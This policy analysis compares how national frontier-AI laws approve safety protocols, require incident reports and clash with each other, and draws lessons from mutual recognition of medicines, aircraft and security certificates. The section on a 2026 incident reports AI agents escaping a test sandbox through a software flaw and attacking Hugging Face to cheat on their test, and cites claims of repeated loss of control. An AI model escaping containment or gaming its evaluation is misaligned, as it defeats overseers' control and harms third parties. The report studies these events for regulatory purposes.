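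In the United States, the July FRONTIER text would treat the posting as deployment because it makes the model available for copying and modification. Under existing law, the Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions involving technology from countries it considers adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could stop American businesses from hosting Kimi, but it would be unlikely to stop a criminal who has a copy from using it.

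State law would probably require less of Moonshot than of OpenAI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws use revenue only to decide which developers count as "large". A company with a very big model but modest revenue could therefore still have some reporting duties as a frontier developer, but California would not require it to publish a protocol.

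Another bill includes a reasonable safety rule that open weights can make impossible to follow. Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a requirement that developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI can do this because the model runs on computers it controls, but Moonshot cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer in Toronto. If the requirement applied to such copies, Moonshot could comply only by not releasing the weights.

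A host state has more influence over Moonshot's own app. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea at the privacy regulator's request, and restored them in April after making changes. The suspension and changes protected Koreans who used DeepSeek's service, but the weights remained available. Suspending an app would therefore achieve very little for a model whose main danger is misuse by skilled attackers.

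### The case for each kind of approval

Both cases favor the home state if the aim is to stop a dangerous model before anyone can misuse it. The home state can also get the best evidence, because a protocol contains promises about training, security and internal decisions that outsiders cannot check by querying a finished model. Host states may depend on the home state even for access to the finished model. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) lists as unresolved whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

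A refusal by the home state also protects more people than a refusal by another state. If Canada banned a foreign model because it was too good at hacking, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a Canadian hospital. The ban would work better against a model that gave Canadian patients dangerous medical advice, since it would keep the model away from most of the people at risk. Most protocols focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which cross borders much more easily than bad advice.

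But the home government may have the wrong incentives. It answers to its own voters, collects taxes from the developer and may want the model for its own security agencies. In June, American officials wanted to delay Anthropic's models until US systems were secure, but they had no duty to wait until Kenya's hospitals were secure too. A thorough American review could therefore protect Americans and still allow a release before other countries were prepared. The Brennan Center (2026) called the June ban chaotic and suggested that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI, a worrying prospect for governments that would have to rely on its decisions.

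If the host state decides whether to approve the protocol, the exposed population can vote out the government responsible, at least in a democracy. That government can also apply its own law about what a model should refuse to do. But some host states have much more bargaining power than others. A developer that wants European customers has good reason to satisfy the AI Office. If Kenya demanded an equally expensive review, the same developer might leave, and Kenyans would lose a useful product while remaining exposed to attacks from abroad.

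The two governments could divide the work according to their powers. The home state could approve the parts of a protocol that deal with training, internal use and the protection of weights, and each host state could decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release to its own public. Canada would then not have to certify security procedures in San Francisco that it cannot inspect. But it would still have to trust the American decision on the parts it could not see, which may be the most important.

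Internal use is the largest gap. A company may use a powerful model for months to write code or conduct AI research without offering it to anyone. During that time, someone could steal the weights, or the model could take harmful actions on the internet. Such use is also becoming more important. Hashim and colleagues wrote in November that fears of rapid, uncontrolled progress had increased because a report suggested that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's own development. People in other countries would be exposed to the consequences even if the model was never sold there.

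The EU AI Act's preamble generally excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. The AI Office might argue that a model that writes most of the code for a public product is essential to that product, but a company would probably contest this. American proposals go further. The July FRONTIER text would require a protocol to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, and SAFE would require testing before internal use, but neither would give Korea or Britain a right to see the results.

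A host state could try to use its market as leverage. Korea might let OpenAI sell its public models there only if the company also disclosed its risk assessments for internal ones. OpenAI would weigh its Korean revenue against the value of keeping the information secret. Even if the company agreed, the US government might forbid the disclosure on security grounds. Korea would then have to decide whether to ban products it had no particular reason to think unsafe.

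## How different national standards would interact

Korea's decision would depend partly on what other governments already required of the same company. A developer that sells its models worldwide must follow several sets of rules. These differ in which models they cover, which harms count and how soon the developer must report an accident. The table compares the main ones as of December 2026. The EU row combines the AI Act with the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act.

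| Regime | Models and developers covered | Risks that count | What the developer publishes | Outside checks | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | More than 10^25 operations of training compute, by presumption | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation; others if relevant | Summaries of its protocol and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
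| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk, with a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage | Its protocol, and a report on each new model | None required | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | As in California | None required | 72 hours |
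| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Its protocol, and a report on each new model | Annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | Risks throughout the model's life | No safety results; they go to the ministry | None required | Set by ministerial notice |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models that developers volunteer and that meet a classified benchmark | Cyberattacks | Nothing | Government tests | None |

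Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Regulators use it as a rough sign of how capable the model will be. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token of training text. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25.

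The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, its term for the severe risks of the most capable models. The three American states and Korea would leave it out. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold within a few years.

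Korea's draft safety notice added risk-based criteria to the compute threshold, as Baker Botts explains, so training compute alone may not bring a model under the safety duties. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model yet met the standard, although outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4 above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a government may have to ask a company whether the law covers its model.

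The American cyber benchmark measures ability instead of size. A small, efficient model could meet it while staying below every compute threshold, and a huge model with poor hacking skills could exceed those thresholds without meeting the benchmark.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The EU's list is broader and includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes. If a political group used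 a model to mislead millions of voters, the developer might have a problem under EU rules but probably not under California's. OpenAI wrote its own protocol for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so an attack that killed 60 people could count under California's law but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

The outside checks also have different purposes. The EU code calls for independent evaluators to test the model, while Illinois requires an auditor to check whether the developer complied with its obligations (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company could pass the Illinois audit by following a weak protocol, and a model could do well in the European tests even if its developer had ignored many of its own rules.

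### One incident under several laws

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a secure test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agents exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test they were taking. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible.

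California's law did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception, though a lawyer might argue that the escape fits this category. New York's law uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference even if the law had been in force.

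The EU's code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case because the Act generally doesn't cover purely internal use. Under the code, OpenAI had five days to report the incident after learning that its models were involved. If it learned this on July 16, the deadline was July 21, the day of its public statement.

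*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had heard about the attack from a company blog post. OpenAI may have sent the AI Office a confidential report that he did not know about. If OpenAI sent no report, the Commission could not yet have fined it, because its power to impose fines began on August 2.

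California pursued OpenAI under a general law against unfair business practices. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. The state sued on November 16. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If OpenAI did respond to subpoenas this way, a foreign regulator with less power over it could have even more trouble getting documents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen the AI safety law, which it had lobbied against the year before.

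A deadlier incident would trigger all of these laws. Suppose that at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, OpenAI learns that an escaped agent has shut down the computers at a hospital in Lyon and that a patient has died as a result. The company sells the underlying model in Europe, the United States and Korea.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | March 3 if the disruption is serious and irreversible; otherwise March 6 for the cyberattack; March 11 for the death |
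| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Noon on March 4 |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | March 16 |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Within the time limits of its safety notice |

If lives were still in danger, California and New York would each require OpenAI to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on March 2. As worded, both laws might allow that authority to be the French police. Illinois would also require a report to its emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP (2026). Korea's older network law sets a separate 24-hour deadline, but it applies to online services that suffer a break-in, not to the developer whose model caused it.

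The EU's initial report is the fastest of the ordinary reports and one of the most detailed. It must include the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and what the company plans to do. OpenAI would then update it at least every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident arose from internal use.

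If the hospital were in Nairobi, Kenya might get no report. California's law lists the bodies to which officials may forward incident reports, and none is a foreign government. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets New York's office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and does not limit these to American ones. Kenya might therefore learn the details from New York's financial regulator.

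### How one country's rules affect another's

For many duties, a developer's cheapest option is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. A company that has to build a 72-hour reporting system for New York has little reason to maintain a slower one for California. Published documents also reach other countries without any agreement, since anyone in Kenya can read a protocol that California requires OpenAI to put on its website. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard. When the Commission published the EU's code, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that it could have a similar influence worldwide.

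Developers may spread a strict rule once it exists, but legislators can also adopt a weaker one for the sake of uniformity. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which Illinois also adopted, but weakened other parts of its law to bring it closer to California's. It cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the definition of a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

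A developer may delay its product in a market, or offer a different version there, if following a rule would cost more than the market is worth. In 2024, Meta withheld the versions of its Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images from companies and individuals based in the EU. It had complained about unpredictable European regulation, mainly over the use of personal data for training. The license still let Europeans use products that others had built on the models, so the restriction affected European developers more than the public. Meta later refused to sign the EU's code, while Google and OpenAI agreed to, as ITPro reported. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, but it had to show its compliance some other way.

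A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules. No frontier developer has openly done so to avoid a safety law. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but apparently because of tensions between the United States and China, including American limits on investment. Moving is a poor way to avoid most current laws because they also apply to models from elsewhere. If OpenAI moved from California to Texas, it would still have to follow New York's law to sell its models in New York.

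A developer may be more tempted to move one activity than the whole company. It could set up a subsidiary in a country with no rules on internal use, train a model there and use it only for research. New York's law would not apply if the model had no link to the state, and the EU's would generally not apply to purely internal work. The subsidiary would still need chips, electricity and skilled staff, and fewer countries can offer those than lenient laws.

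### When one law requires what another forbids

A developer facing two different deadlines can usually satisfy both by meeting the shorter one, but it cannot comply with both states' laws if the host state requires access that the home state prohibits. The Commission can now require access to a model, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it was willing to cut off foreign users. The two powers have not yet conflicted, because the American directive ended a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

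Another complete ban on foreign use of a new model might cause little conflict. OpenAI could not sell the model in the EU, so most of the EU's rules would not apply to it. A partial ban would be harder to reconcile with those rules. Suppose the US government lets OpenAI sell a model to Europeans with its safeguards on, but forbids it to give any foreign government a version without them. The AI Office then demands that version to find out what the model can do.

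If OpenAI handed over the version, it would violate American export law, and individuals can go to prison for such violations. If it refused, it would risk an EU fine, and it might still be penalized for refusing even if it later withdrew the model.

The AI Act has no general exception for a company whose own government forbids it to comply. A European court might reduce the fine because OpenAI had no lawful way to provide the model, but might not excuse the refusal altogether. American courts have been strict in similar disputes. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against giving evidence to foreign courts did not stop an American court from ordering a French company to produce evidence.

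Each jurisdiction's reporting rules also give priority to its own law. The EU's code lets a developer redact incident reports where "other Union law" requires it, an exception that would not cover an American secrecy order. California lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect US national security or to comply with federal or state law, but its rules do not mention foreign law.

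A Chinese developer could face the same problem. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office asked Moonshot for safety records kept in Beijing, Moonshot might need the Chinese government's approval first. If the government refused, Moonshot could not comply with both the AI Office's request and Chinese law.

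Secrecy can also cause a partial conflict. If the classified American benchmark revealed a serious weakness in a model, OpenAI might know about it but be unable to describe it in its report to the AI Office. The report could then be accurate but omit the most worrying result. An informal American request, like the one in September to keep models from UK AISI, would put OpenAI in a weaker legal position, because the company could hardly tell a European court that American law had forced it to refuse.

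The United States and China resolved a similar conflict over company audits. American law requires US inspectors to check the work of firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years, China did not let them fully inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because the audit records might contain state secrets. In 2020, Congress passed a law that could remove companies from American exchanges if their auditors remained off limits to inspectors. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and US inspectors examined the records in Hong Kong that autumn. In December, the American regulator announced that it had complete access for the first time.

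The companies could not have solved this themselves, because obeying either government's order meant breaking the other's law. The governments had to reach an agreement, and the United States got one because Chinese companies badly wanted access to American investors. The EU has comparable leverage over American AI developers, but Kenya does not.

### Technical standards and mappings

Common technical standards can remove some of these differences before they cause a conflict. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish standards for AI. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes a management system in which a company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them, keeps records and corrects failures. An outside body can certify that a company meets this standard, and the company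 can then show the same certificate to regulators in several countries.

Some frontier AI laws already allow for such standards. California and New York require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their protocols. Under the EU's code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the code's provisions. If an international standard set out how to protect model weights from theft, for example, OpenAI might use the same evidence in both the EU and California.

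In the EU, some standards have legal effect. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators must presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Most of this work concerns high-risk uses such as hiring software, not the severe risks of frontier models. Delays to the standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. Frontier model developers can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance until a suitable standard exists.

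Standards bodies often take several years to agree on a text, but a developer may revise its protocol several times a year. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A standard for general procedures can last that long, but one that specified a particular cyber test would probably be out of date before it was finished.

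Governments can also publish a mapping, sometimes called a crosswalk, a table that matches the corresponding parts of two frameworks. In 2023, NIST and Singapore's government mapped NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify, a Singaporean system for testing AI. In 2024, the United States and Japan published mappings between the NIST framework and Japan's guidelines for businesses. The mapped frameworks are general and do not set rules for approving frontier models.

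A company that has already tested its system's security and recorded the results under the NIST framework can use the mapping between that framework and AI Verify to see which parts of AI Verify deal with security. It can then reuse its records and add only what is missing. The mapping also makes it easier for an official in Singapore to find the relevant American evidence. This saves them both time, and neither government has to change its requirements.

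But mapping terms between two frameworks does not show that they give equal protection. A mapping would reasonably pair "serious incident" in the EU with "critical safety incident" in California, since developers must report both to the authorities. Yet the attack on Hugging Face appears to have met only one of the two definitions. Showing that two rules are equivalent would require comparing what they cover, how strict they are and whether officials enforce them. Maximum fines, for instance, are far higher under the EU AI Act than under Korea's law.

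ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar limit, because an auditor could confirm that a developer has a process for deciding whether to release a model, and follows it, without judging whether the developer's risk threshold is acceptable. Two developers could both be certified even if one refused to release any model that helps a novice make a biological weapon and the other accepted a good deal of such help.

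California and New York accept equivalent incident-reporting rules in place of their own, but only American federal ones. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule no longer has to meet California's separately. Breaking the federal rule then also violates California's law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chose to follow it. New York has nearly the same provision but still requires copies of the reports.

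California's recognition provision is one-sided, applies only within the United States, and covers only incident reports. California could not use it to accept a report made under the EU's code, even if the EU's deadline were stricter. The legislature would first have to extend the provision to foreign rules, and officials would then have to check that the EU's definition of an incident covered everything that California's did.

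### Whether several standards are better than one

When authorities use different standards, one can catch a mistake that another misses. Suppose two authorities each have a one in five chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in 25. If they use the same tests and definitions, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the chance stays close to one in five.

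The Hugging Face attack supports the case for having different national standards. The three American states' laws share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so an incident outside California's definition will often be outside the other two as well. The EU's rules were written differently and gave it a much stronger basis for requiring a report. A single worldwide standard based on California's law would have left the same gap in every country.

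The main argument against having different standards is the work of complying with them all. After the imaginary attack in Lyon, the engineers trying to stop the agent would also have to explain the attack to several governments, each with its own form and deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard, despite its similarities to California's. Latham & Watkins says the EU's code may also require audit and compliance structures that conflict with those a company already has. A company the size of OpenAI can pay for this work, but a smaller competitor might have to take people away from safety research.

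Governments would also bear some of the cost if every country wrote its own tests, because they would all compete for the same few experts. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, and the chairs of the EU's safety chapter had recommended 100 for its AI safety unit. Tiedrich argues in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) that countries with very different approaches to regulation increasingly agree that current evaluations are inadequate, and that better ones could lower costs.

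Some differences between national standards are more useful than others. If two countries define a serious incident differently, one definition may cover a case that the other misses, but requiring a second reporting form for the same facts adds little safety. Governments could agree on one form for the basic facts of an incident and still keep their own definitions and thresholds.

Different rules also let governments learn from one another, if they publish the results. Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. If the audits reveal violations that the companies' own reports left out, California and New York will have a good reason to require audits too. If auditors mostly repeat what the companies tell them, other governments can avoid the expense.

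## How mutual recognition works for medicines, aircraft and secure computing products

Regulators in other industries also have too few experts to check everything twice. A drug factory in Ireland may supply both European and American patients, and if regulators from both places inspect it, they have fewer inspectors left for a factory that nobody has visited in years. Many regulators therefore accept part of each other's work, though rarely all of it.

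| System | What an authority accepts from abroad | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| EU–US agreement of 1998 | Foreign laboratories' tests against its own rules | The rules |
| EU–US inspections of medicine factories | The other side's findings of fact | Approval of each medicine, and the right to inspect anyway |
| Project Orbis, for cancer drugs | Nothing automatically; agencies share their reviews | The whole decision |
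| Aircraft agreements | Much of the home authority's technical work | Its own certificate |
| Common Criteria, for secure computing products | Security certificates, up to a set level | The choice of products for classified information |

### Testing against another country's rules

In 1998, the United States and what is now the EU signed an agreement on conformity assessment, or checking whether a product meets a set of rules. The copy published by NIST includes annexes on electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices.

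Suppose a company in Munich makes wireless routers for the American market. Under the agreement, an approved German laboratory can test them against American limits on radio interference, and American officials accept the result. Likewise, a laboratory in Texas can test routers going to Europe against European limits. The arrangement would work even if the two sides' limits were very different, because each laboratory applies the rules of the place where the product will be sold.

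Each side has to trust the other's laboratories. The preamble in *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* makes recognition depend on confidence that the other side's assessments will remain reliable. The agreement also has separate articles on monitoring laboratories, suspending them and removing them from the list, as the contents in Lexaris' *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States* show. The agreement can therefore continue after a bad laboratory is removed.

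Even this limited form of recognition proved difficult. The electrical safety annex broke down because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself. The medicines annex did not work as planned either.

### Inspecting medicine factories

The medicines annex dealt with good manufacturing practice, the procedures that keep a factory's products pure and at the right strength. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) published the American rule that put the annex into effect. Under that rule, the importing side could normally endorse the exporting side's inspection reports once it had found that side's regulatory system equivalent. But the two sides never fully implemented the annex, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of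 the Pharmaceutical Annex*, recalled that the benefits had seemed obvious when the FDA and the EU first discussed relying on each other's inspections. The two sides did not have a working system until 2017.

*Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) rewrote the annex between the EU and the US to require each side to assess the other's regulators first. The EU had to assess only the FDA, but the FDA had to assess 28 national systems because each EU country runs its own inspections.

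The FDA had to decide whether each authority was "capable". A capable authority needed the legal power to inspect, trained inspectors, enough resources, a way to manage conflicts of interest and the means to act against a dangerous factory, but its procedures did not have to be identical to the FDA's. As evidence, each authority sent the FDA four inspection reports, training files, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of the factories in its territory. It also had to undergo an audit that FDA staff could observe, and send the auditors' report.

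The FDA promised a decision within 70 days of receiving the translated documents, and assigned two teams, each handling one authority at a time. If every assessment had taken the full 70 days, all 28 would have taken

(28 / 2) × 70 = 980 days.

The first documents were due by January 1, 2017, and the FDA had to finish by July 15, 2019. If the FDA received everything on time but missed that deadline, the annex would terminate. The FDA recognized the last authority, Slovakia's, on July 11, 2019, four days before the deadline.

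The United States and the European Union began accepting each other's inspections in November 2017, when the FDA had approved the first eight of the 28 European authorities. The countries that were ready benefited immediately, without waiting for the slower ones.

Under the annex, accepting a report means relying on its factual findings. If French inspectors discover that a factory keeps poor cleaning records, the FDA should normally accept that finding without sending its own team. But the FDA still decides under American law whether the problem is serious enough to keep the factory's products out of the United States. The annex also leaves each side to decide whether a medicine works and is safe enough to sell.

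An authority can reject a particular report if, for example, the report contradicts itself or patients have received defective products. It must explain why. Either side can also inspect a factory in the other's territory after giving notice, though this should be exceptional.

If the problem is the foreign authority itself, the other side can suspend recognition. The side that suspends must give objective reasons in writing and, if asked, discuss what corrections are needed. It continues to accept reports the authority issued before the suspension unless it sees a danger to health. To keep its recognition, each European authority must undergo an audit every five or six years, and the FDA may observe these audits.

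The EU and the United States extended the system to veterinary medicines in May 2023, starting with 16 EU countries, and the FDA finished assessing the remaining countries on May 29, 2026. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections of factories in third countries, such as India. Human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma are still outside the system, although the 2017 annex required a joint committee to consider including them by July 2022.

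### Reviewing a drug together and deciding separately

Approving a medicine requires judging whether its benefits justify its risks, and regulators are much less willing to accept a foreign regulator's judgment on this. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) found that, among the medium and large regulators it considered, only those of Mexico and, more recently, Britain and New Zealand used full recognition of foreign approvals.

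Britain's fastest route takes 60 days, but it excludes the first drug of a new class, cell and tissue therapies, and drugs that have only conditional approval elsewhere. Britain therefore accepts foreign decisions mainly on kinds of products that regulators already understand. Skerritt and his co-authors want fewer exclusions. Their paper comes partly from Eli Lilly, a drug company that would benefit from faster approvals, but the exclusions do limit how much work recognition can save.

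Project Orbis lets regulators work together on promising cancer drugs while each makes its own decisions. The FDA started it in May 2019 with Australia and Canada, and FDA's *Project Orbis* now also lists Brazil, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland as partners. The company must authorize the agencies to share information about its application. The agencies then hold regular calls and share their questions for the company, so that it does not have to answer the same one several times. FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each agency still conducts its own review and keeps its own timetable. In the first case, Canada approved the drugs for a slightly different use than Australia and the United States did.

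How closely the agencies cooperate depends on when the company applies. MHRA's *Project Orbis*, the British medicines regulator's guidance, describes three types of review:

- In Type A, the company applies to Britain within 30 days of applying to the FDA, and the two agencies review the drug at the same time.
- In Type B, it applies later, but the reviews may still overlap.
- In Type C, the FDA has normally already decided, and it gives Britain its written review.

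Type C is the most common, according to Skerritt and colleagues, so much of Project Orbis consists of one agency reading another's finished work.

*Project Orbis* (2024), by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, compares 31 applications within the project to 41 outside it, from 2020 and 2021. Companies in the project typically applied in Switzerland 33 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 168 days for the others. The Swiss review took about 236 days for Orbis applications and 314 for the others. For new substances, Swissmedic and the FDA made the same decision in 88% of Orbis cases and 82% of the others.

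The time savings are large, though the project selects especially promising drugs, which may be easier to review. The six-percentage-point difference in agreement is weak evidence, because with at most 31 applications it amounts to no more than two decisions. The agencies agree 82% of the time without the project, so their standards are clearly similar already. Even so, if Swiss law had required automatic acceptance of FDA approvals, the outcome would have changed for roughly one in eight new substances within the project.

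The Access Consortium goes further by dividing up the work. Its members, the medium-sized regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, each review part of an application, such as the clinical trials or the manufacturing data, and check one another's reports. Each then makes its own decision. They had approved 60 new substances this way by the end of 2023. This is close to the "complementary testing" that the European Commission once hoped AI institutes would achieve.

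### Aircraft certificates and the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely more heavily on each other's technical work. An authority approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. For a Boeing aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the first certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates it, issuing its own approval after a more limited review. An EU–US agreement, in force since 2011, and its technical procedures set the terms. EASA concentrates on new features, difficult compliance questions, and differences between European and American rules.

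To do this, EASA has to know what is new. Boeing applied to both authorities in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner from the 1960s. The new model had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in some conditions. MCAS took its readings from only one sensor. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

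EASA looked closely at the new engines, wing controls and cockpit displays. But its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical. The FAA and EASA both approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA did not have full information either. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a criminal case that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. EASA might not have learned what Boeing was hiding even if it had an excellent relationship with the FAA.

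EASA grounded the 737 MAX on March 12, 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then decided to do its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists EASA's conditions, which included an independent review that went beyond Boeing's proposed changes. About 20 experts worked on the case for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). That is roughly 33 person-years of work, or most of a year for the EU AI Office's entire evaluation unit.

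The experts reviewed the whole flight control system, audited Boeing and one of its suppliers, and ran their own flight and simulator tests. They found that damage to a single bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a fault that the original certification should have ruled out. Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA also imposed its own limits, such as banning the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches to airports because its simulator tests had not fully shown that they were safe.

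EASA cleared the 737 MAX on January 27, 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. AINonline's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had run its own tests and not relied on others. In one failure case, however, EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

A more independent review in 2017 might have caught the problem with MCAS, but a second authority can overlook a fault even in an area that it chooses to check. During the original validation, EASA examined how Boeing applied the wiring rules but missed the wiring fault. It also looked at how crews would handle false airspeed readings, but it established only after the crashes that the procedure gave pilots too much to do.

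Ky told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had led EASA to become less and less involved in projects that the FAA approved, and that EASA would now be more independent. The EU stayed in the agreement and kept the system of validation, but planned to accept less of the FAA's work without checking it.

### Certificates for secure computing products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A company describes what its product should protect against, a licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a Japanese ministry can buy a firewall with a Canadian certificate without asking for a second evaluation.

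Authorizing members of the Common Criteria arrangement issue certificates and accept those of other members, while consuming members only accept them. Countries without their own laboratories, such as Ethiopia and Bangladesh, can therefore use the system. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) announced Cyprus as the 36th member in August 2025. Only 18 members were issuing certificates at the last published count, in March 2023.

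A country that wants to issue certificates must first show it is competent. Experts from other members watch it carry out an evaluation and examine its procedures, and they repeat the assessment periodically. Consuming members don't need to be assessed, since other members don't rely on their work.

The standard has seven assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. At level 2, the laboratory mainly tests the product and studies documents about its design. At level 4, it also examines some of the code. Members used to recognize certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, although they can accept more demanding evaluations that follow detailed requirements members have agreed for that type of product. They made this change because they wanted different laboratories to get comparable results, which is harder when an evaluation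 depends more on expert judgment.

A company can still get a German certificate at level 5, but other members do not have to recognize the part above the limit. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that each German certificate indicates whether and how the arrangement covers it. A smaller group of European countries agreed to recognize each other's certificates at higher levels. The EU now has its own certification scheme based on the same standard, and the Swedish certification body, CSEC, has published procedures for running it alongside the wider arrangement.

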